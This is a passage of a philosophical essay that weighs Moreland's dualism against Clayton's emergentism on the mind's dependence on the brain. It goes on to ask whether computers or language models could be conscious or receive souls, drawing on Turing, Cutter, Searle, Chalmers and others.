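Clayton's theism gives Moreland another ground for objection. Clayton thinks naturalism cannot adequately explain why anything exists, why people have real obligations, or why religious experience is so widespread. He thinks emergence by itself supports at most an emergent deity, a divine quality that the universe gradually acquires, and does not prove that there is a God. Moreland once raised the possibility of an emergent deity as a difficulty. Lee (1999), in *Emergent God (Moreland)*, quotes him as saying that if mind can emerge from matter, nothing prevents a "large-scale Mind" from emerging later. Clayton accepts this possibility, but the God he believes in did not emerge from anything.

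Moreland argues that Clayton's God should be the model for every other person. Clayton says that God is a conscious agent and that human beings are conscious agents in an analogous sense. Moreland replies that if God is an immaterial mind without separable parts, human persons should presumably be like that too. He adds that someone who already believes in one immaterial mind cannot dismiss souls as an extravagant new category.

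Moreland answered Mackie that the idea of an agent includes no mechanism. By the same reasoning, one could reply to Moreland that the idea need not include what the agent is made of. God and a human being could then both know and choose, though only the human has a brain. Clayton also has a theological reason for treating them differently. In his 2000 article he argued that all created things share a finite nature, in contrast with an infinite creator. His claim that there is one kind of stuff was meant to apply only to creation.

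Clayton conceded in a note to that article that his theory makes the mental depend on the physical, while traditional belief makes the physical depend on the spiritual. He thought that either the theory would need correction from another source or Christian belief would need significant revision. In *How Radically Can God Be Reconceived before Ceasing to Be God?*, Clayton (2017) discusses panentheism, the view he favours, on which the world exists within God but God is more than the world. He compares God's relation to the world with the mind's relation to the body, but the comparison cannot extend to the mind's origin, because on his account the human mind comes from the body.

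Moreland accuses Clayton of a related inconsistency. Clayton treats minds as emergent but appeals to God to explain moral obligation, although some moral philosophers treat values as emergent properties. Moreland argues that Clayton needs to explain why he accepts emergence for minds but not for values.

### Dualism as Clayton describes it

Moreland's argument about dualism is stronger than Clayton's. Clayton portrays dualists as believing that there are only two kinds of property and that the mind is outside space and time and independent of matter. Moreland replies that no one thinks human minds exist outside time, that many dualists locate the mind in space, and that dualists accept constant interaction between mind and brain. William Hasker even holds that the soul emerges from a sufficiently complex brain. Moreland challenges Clayton to name one contemporary dualist who would object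 to the correlations neuroscientists have found.

Clayton was still making the charge in 2017. He wrote that conservatives like the theologian John Cooper challenge established correlations between neurology and experience, and that many of them are dualists, but he gave no example of a correlation they reject. He had been more careful in 2000, when he acknowledged moderate dualists such as the neuroscientist John Eccles, whose research programme he thought more respectable than Descartes's.

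A dualist can accept the correlations without having had any reason to expect them. Clayton cites research in which frontotemporal degeneration damaged patients' grammar, while Alzheimer's disease damaged patients' grasp of meaning. A dualist can say that the soul needs a working brain to use language, as a pianist needs a working piano. But if understanding belongs to the soul, that idea gives no reason to expect that damage to a particular brain region would take away understanding itself. Clayton could make this argument without misdescribing anyone. His complaint about energy is weaker, because he speculates about "mental energy" himself, which Moreland reasonably finds no less strange than a soul.

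### Swamp Man and the history of minds

Moreland also attacks Clayton's condition that the lower level must come first in natural history. He uses Swamp Man, a thought experiment that Donald Davidson made famous. A man called Joe walks past a tree stump as lightning strikes it, and the stump turns into an exact duplicate of him, whom Moreland calls Smoe. Moreland thinks Smoe has the same emergent mental states as Joe because their brains are exactly alike. But Smoe did not evolve, so Moreland concludes that Clayton's condition wrongly implies that Smoe's mental states are not emergent, and that nobody could tell the difference by examining the two men.

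This does not work as an objection to the condition itself, because the condition concerns levels, not individuals. Matter existed before minds did, and that would still be true if a man came from a tree stump this afternoon. Clayton also describes the dependence of minds on evolution as "neither logical nor metaphysical", so he is describing how minds actually arose, not how they would have to arise in every imaginable case.

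The example is a stronger objection to Clayton's answer to Kim in the 2003 paper. There he said that mental properties depend on the brain's whole evolutionary history as well as its present state. If that history only explains how brains came about, it cannot give Joe's decision any power that Smoe's lacks. If it does give Joe's decision extra power, two physically identical men could differ in what their decisions can do. Davidson accepted a similar result for meaning, since he thought that Swamp Man's words would not refer to anything. It is harder to believe that disliking a smell could not cause Smoe to open a window.

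### Near-death and possession reports

Moreland's evidence against the mind's dependence on the brain includes thought experiments about zombies, inverted experience and disembodied minds. If the dependence Clayton claims holds only as a matter of natural fact, such possibilities do not refute it, but actual cases of minds working without brains would. Moreland offers the case of a girl who had been under water for about nineteen minutes before the paediatrician Melvin Morse revived her. She later described her family's clothes, the meal her mother had been preparing at home, and the doctors' work in the emergency room.

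Sam Parnia and colleagues have since tried to test such reports by placing pictures on high shelves in hospitals, visible only from near the ceiling. Their 2014 study covered 2,060 cardiac arrests. Two survivors described seeing and hearing their own resuscitation, but neither had been in a room with a shelf. In 2023 the team published a study of 567 cardiac arrests in which they recorded brain activity as well. None of the 28 survivors they interviewed identified the hidden image. Some patients' brain waves returned towards normal as long as an hour into resuscitation, so the brain may have been active when people had experiences during cardiac arrest. The studies do not explain every report, but they give no good reason to think that anyone has perceived the world without a brain.

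The possession reports are weaker evidence. Moreland lists symptoms that he says recur across cultures, reactions to the name of Jesus, objects that move by themselves, and private information that the exorcist's accuser could not have known. He relies on stories from colleagues, including a professor who said he saw metal objects fly across a room. Such testimony does not rule out error, exaggeration or trickery. Even if it were accurate, it would show that demons exist, not that human minds can exist without brains, and Clayton already believes that God is a mind that needs no brain.

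### How close the two come

Apart from the question of demons, Moreland and Clayton give surprisingly similar accounts of how God might have produced human minds. Clayton wrote in 2000 that theologians might explain why the biological world gives rise to emergent properties. In 2006 he described how God could choose the universe's laws, tendencies and starting conditions so that intelligent life would be likely, or even virtually inevitable, without further intervention.

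Clayton excludes divine intervention in physical processes for a moral reason. He argues that if God once diverted a boulder to save some hikers, God would be responsible for failing to divert every other boulder, landslide and tsunami. He and Steven Knapp call this the "not even once" principle. It still allows God to influence creatures that can respond to a "lure" without being forced. Clayton thinks these include human beings and perhaps many other animals.

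Moreland says his argument does not require God to create each new property when it appears (p. 154). He cites Howard Van Till, who thinks God placed all the potentialities in matter at the beginning and they emerged later. On that account, a brain could produce the smell of ammonia by a regular law, just as Clayton supposes, and a neuroscientist would find nothing to distinguish the two theories. The two theories still differ over whether the person who smells the ammonia has a soul, and over what God adds to the explanation. Clayton thinks a theist may explain the law by God's purposes, but that emergence does not require such an explanation. Moreland thinks the law has no explanation without those purposes.

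## Whether a mind could emerge from computation

If God put the potential for minds into matter at the beginning, as Van Till supposes, silicon as well as nerve cells might have that potential. Moreland denies that a computer could ever be conscious, but argues for this only briefly. Clayton discusses artificial intelligence in his 2000 article, but for another purpose.

### What Moreland and Clayton say about machines

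*Do We Have Souls?*, by the blogger David Craig, reproduces Moreland's interview with the journalist Lee Strobel for *The Case for a Creator* (2004). In it, Moreland says that a computer has no awareness or point of view. He argues that even a superintelligent computer that imitated a conscious person "can never truly become conscious", because consciousness is immaterial. He says that someone who knew every circuit in a computerised bat could predict everything it would do. Knowing a real bat's organs as thoroughly might make its behaviour equally predictable, but the person would still have no idea what it is like to be a bat.

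The example shows that physical knowledge can miss an experience, but not that the computerised bat has none. If a complete study of the real bat's organs would miss its inner life, a complete study of the computerised bat's circuits might miss one too.

Moreland has added little since. Mind Matters' *Of AI and Aliens* (2023) reports his view that AI lacks understanding and cannot be conscious, but mostly quotes his fear that people will prefer AI-generated worship and sexual fantasy to real churches and marriages. In the nearly 400 pages of *The Substance of Consciousness* (2023), Brandon Rickabaugh and Moreland give AI a short passage and, near the end, about two pages. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2023), they list AI among the subjects that dualists could usefully research. A detailed argument about computers therefore has to be drawn from what Moreland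 says about brains.

Clayton uses AI as a parallel for the study of persons. To pass the Turing test, programmers had to build a machine whose answers people could not tell from human ones. They first relied on computing power, but by the time Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess they had added rules of thumb and higher-level criteria. Clayton approves of later theorists of computation who also considered meaning and context. He concludes that neuroscience likewise needs help from the human sciences. He does not say whether any of these machines could be conscious.

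Clayton's theory leaves open whether a computer could have a mind. A computer consists of the same kind of stuff as everything else and can be very complex. But one of his conditions is that a higher level could not exist without the level below it. If the level below mind is life, a lifeless computer cannot have a mind, but if any sufficiently complex organisation is enough, perhaps it can. Clayton describes human mentality as a feature of "a very complex biological structure", which suggests that a mind requires life but does not commit him to that view.

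### From programs to experiences

Moreland's premises support the following argument, though he does not make it himself. Imagine a device that detects ammonia. The gas changes the electrical resistance of a sensor, a program compares the reading with stored values, and a motor opens the window. An engineer can deduce all this from the circuits and the code. A larger program could also name the gas, look up the last leak and print a complaint about the smell. These abilities are all structural properties, because they consist in how the parts are arranged and affect one another. If the experience of smelling is a simple property, the engineer could not deduce that the device smells anything, however many parts and relations were added to the description.

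C. D. Broad argued that even an archangel who knew all the physical facts about nerves could not deduce from them what ammonia smells like. People know that brains accompany experience because they have both. Nobody yet has that kind of evidence about a computer, but lacking it doesn't show that computers have no experience.

One could draw three conclusions from the argument, and each needs more than the one above it.

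| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Nobody could tell from a machine's design that it was conscious | Experience does not follow from structure |
| No natural process could make a machine conscious | In addition, no law of nature or built-in tendency of matter connects such a structure with experience |
| No machine could be conscious | In addition, God would never give a machine a mind |

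Clayton can accept that a computer's design would not reveal consciousness, since he says the same about brains. He has to reject any claim that no laws can connect structure with experience, because his theory needs such laws. Moreland thinks that brains cannot produce consciousness by natural processes alone, so even if he is right, computers are no less able than brains to produce it that way.

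To rule out conscious machines altogether, Moreland needs a reason that applies to computers but not to people. The immateriality of consciousness cannot be that reason, because he thinks human consciousness is immaterial too. Perhaps he meant only that more computation would not make a computer conscious. That would fit the rest of his work but leave God free to give the computer a mind. Moreland's belief that the link between matter and mind is contingent makes this easier to imagine. If God could have paired ammonia's effect on the nerves with a different smell, he could presumably have paired a smell with the state of a chip.

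### Could God give a machine a mind?

Alan Turing considered this question in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He imagined a theologian who objects that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to human beings but not to animals or machines. Turing replied that this limits God's power, since God could give a soul to an elephant, perhaps after improving its brain to suit, and likewise to a machine. He added that people who built such machines would no more usurp God's role than parents do. In a passage that Brian Cutter quotes in *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, Turing says they would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

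Moreland told Strobel that animals have souls, citing Genesis and Ecclesiastes, so he rejects part of the position that Turing attacked. Some Christians go further, such as Bjork (2008), who argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Soul* that Christian theology does not depend on the claim that conscious machines are impossible.

Turing's reply shows only that God could give a machine a soul. Cutter argues that dualists should take seriously the idea that God would. He assumes that people have souls and will one day build machines that match human performance at nearly every task and have an internal organisation broadly like a brain's. On those assumptions, he thinks a dualist should assign a probability above about 0.25 to some machines having souls. He admits that an exact figure is somewhat artificial and does not think the probability is high.

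In his first argument, Cutter imagines aliens who have language, art and governments, and whose nervous systems process information roughly as ours do, but who are made of green goo. He thinks it would be unreasonable for a dualist to dismiss the idea that they have souls. Anyone who dismisses the idea for machines must then find something that souls require and that humans and the aliens have but the machines lack. It can't be a carbon-based body, which the aliens lack, or intelligent behaviour or brain-like organisation, which the machines have.

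Requiring life for a soul might not exclude future machines. A definition of life that includes the aliens cannot mention DNA, so it has to rely on more general functions such as reproduction, growth and the use of energy, and future machines might have enough of these to qualify. Cutter argues against requiring a natural origin by imagining an embryo that scientists assemble molecule by molecule. If it were physically just like a natural embryo, a dualist would expect it to receive a soul.

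Moreland's own work suggests a better candidate. Mind Matters' *The Soul and Human Dignity* (2025) describes his use of Aristotle's distinction between a substance and an aggregate, which is a mere collection of parts. He could say that a living body is a substance, a computer is an aggregate, and only substances have souls. Cutter asks how anyone would know that the aliens were substances. The evidence would be that their parts worked together towards goals and that they developed in an orderly way, and the same might be true of a machine. Just before the embryo received a soul, it was a collection of molecules that scientists had put together, so being a collection at that stage does not prevent something from receiving a soul. Whether God would treat a computer the same way is still uncertain.

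Moreland also argues, in Mind Matters' *Closing Arguments* (2025), that persons do not come in percentages, so someone who has lost 55 percent of her brain is not 45 percent of a person. A computer can lose half its processors, so by the same reasoning it could not itself be a person. But Moreland believes that each of us has an indivisible soul as well as a divisible brain, and a computer could be divisible in the same way a brain is.

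Cutter's second argument is that souls go wherever a body is fit to work with them. A human brain gives the soul detailed information about its surroundings, stores memories the soul can draw on, and controls a body whose behaviour can express fine differences in thought. A rock does none of this, but a machine organised like a brain could do all of it, so it too should have a soul. Cutter supports this with Moreland's own suggestion that a complex mind would be wasted on a simple object. If so, God has a reason to withhold a complex mind from a rock, but it doesn't follow that God gives one to every object that could use it. Cutter concedes that this step is speculative.

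He also worries about free will. Digital computers are effectively deterministic, whereas some philosophers think that brains amplify quantum chance and so leave room for free choices. Moreland could not easily use this difference as an objection. In the 2025 interview he says he thinks unknown factors determine quantum events as well, and he told Strobel that animals have souls but probably no free will. His own views therefore suggest that a deterministic machine might at least have a soul like an animal's.

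Cutter suggests a possible test. Engineers could start two computers in the same physical state, run the same program on both and give them the same input. Suppose someone begins with even odds that the machines have souls. She is certain that machines without souls would give identical outputs, and thinks that machines with souls would give different outputs half the time. If the outputs match, the probability of souls falls to

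(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

If the outputs differ, the probability rises to 1. In practice nobody could be that certain. Stray radiation can change a bit in a computer's memory, and small differences in the order of calculations can change a language model's answer. Engineers would have to rule out many ordinary causes before they considered a soul as the explanation.

### Powers that programs may lack

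Some dualists argue that thinking requires powers that no program could have. Madden describes Descartes's version in *Computers Are Probably Not Conscious, But Nobody Knows Why*. Descartes called reason a "universal instrument" and thought that nobody could build a machine with enough parts to deal with every new situation as people do. Language models that can discuss almost any subject have badly weakened that argument.

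Menuge (2025), in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, grants much about what language models can do, including that GPT-4 could write a version of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes as a Shakespearean play. But he thinks they lack insight into why anything is true. His example is the rule that if P implies Q, and P is true, then Q is true. He argues that a model can learn this rule from its training text, but would have learned a fallacy just as readily from text full of fallacies, and could be retrained to abandon the rule. A student who has followed a proof of the rule, he says, would keep it even after months of exposure to bad arguments.

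The comparison is unfair to the model because retraining changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it processes text. That is more like altering the student's brain than showing her bad arguments. A fairer test would be to give a trained model the bad arguments during a conversation and see whether it stopped using the rule.

Menuge also discusses infinite loops. A colleague of his wrote an index with the entry "Infinite loop: see vicious circle", and another entry that sent the reader back. A reader sees the joke and stops, but a simple program following these entries would continue until something else stopped it. Programmers can add a second program to detect the loop and end it. Menuge considers this but holds that really recognising a loop requires self-consciousness, which he thinks machines lack because they consist of separable parts and have no single, lasting subject.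 His argument therefore depends on the claim that machines are not conscious, and part of his reason for that claim, that machines have separable parts, also applies to brains.

He also relies on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he uses the rules to match the characters by shape and hand back suitable answers. The people outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but he does not. Searle concluded that a computer cannot understand a language merely by running a program, since the man follows the same rules without understanding Chinese. Menuge says that ChatGPT, likewise, can work out that "mat" is a likely word after "the cat sat on the" without knowing what a mat is.

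Many critics answer that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rule book, leave the room and still not understand a word of Chinese. Even then, emergentists cannot infer from the man's ignorance that the system understands nothing, because they believe that a whole can have properties its parts lack. But they would still need a reason to think that it understands Chinese.

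The Chinese Room gives no direct support for souls either. According to Closer to Truth, Searle allowed that people might build a conscious machine, because the brain is a biological machine. He denied only that running a program would be enough. Menuge thinks that no purely physical system would be enough, including the brain, and that people overcome this limit because they have souls. If so, a machine with a soul could overcome it too.

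### Replacing neurons with chips

Emergentists can hold that machines might become conscious through a law of nature, without any special choice by God. David Chalmers defends such a law, the principle of organisational invariance, under which two systems with the same causal organisation have the same kinds of experience, whatever their parts are made of.

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips. Suppose this happens to a woman who is smelling ammonia. Each chip responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so she behaves as before and keeps saying that the smell is strong. If the finished silicon brain has no experience, hers must have disappeared either suddenly or gradually. A sudden loss would mean that replacing one small part ended her entire inner life. A gradual loss would mean that at some stage she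 hardly smelled anything but sincerely insisted that the smell was strong, even though her reasoning still worked normally. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that her experience would continue. He agrees with Moreland that zombies are conceivable, but he thinks the laws of our world exclude them.

Chalmers's argument assumes that a chip could copy everything a neuron does. Moreland has reason to doubt this, because he thinks the soul affects the brain. A chip that copied only the neuron's responses to electrical and chemical signals would leave out its response to the soul. Clayton faces a similar difficulty, since he thinks thoughts affect neurons. He could add that thoughts would emerge from the chips and affect them in the same way, but the argument gives him no independent reason to believe this.

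It also shows little about present language models, which are organised very differently from brains. Some researchers doubt that organisation is what matters for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on being a living organism and that computation may not be enough. Saad, in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, identifies the claim central to this dispute, which is that, at least under the laws of nature, only things with biological states can be conscious. If that is true, present computers are not conscious, for a reason that does not involve souls.

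### Emergent abilities and signs of consciousness

AI researchers use "emergent" in another sense. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability of language models emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Menuge makes the related point that programmers did not expect ChatGPT to learn the basic rules of English grammar.

Some sudden gains come from the way researchers score the answers, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit number and scores only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 50 percent of the time, it gets the whole number right about 0.1 percent of the time. At 80 percent per digit, it succeeds about 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, about 60 percent. Steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a sudden new ability.

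Even a real jump in a model's abilities would be weak emergence, because anyone with the model's weights and enough time could work out its answers by arithmetic, much as the archangel could work out that ammonia dissolves in water. Such abilities surprise the models' builders, but they give Clayton no new example of strong emergence.

Experts disagree about whether AI systems are or soon will be conscious. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Eric Schwitzgebel writes that many leading experts see a substantial chance of conscious AI in the near future. He lists prominent sceptics, including Seth, Searle and the philosopher Ned Block, who think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all. In an earlier draft, Schwitzgebel notes that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious.

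One common way to assess whether a system is conscious is to look for features that scientific theories of consciousness treat as important. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed fourteen such indicators. Some come from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The group assumed, as a working hypothesis, that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Moreland rejects that assumption, so finding all fourteen indicators in a machine would not persuade him that it was conscious. Cutter's argument does not depend on the assumption, but he lists a global workspace among the features that might make a machine fit for a soul, so a dualist who accepted his argument could look for some of the same evidence.
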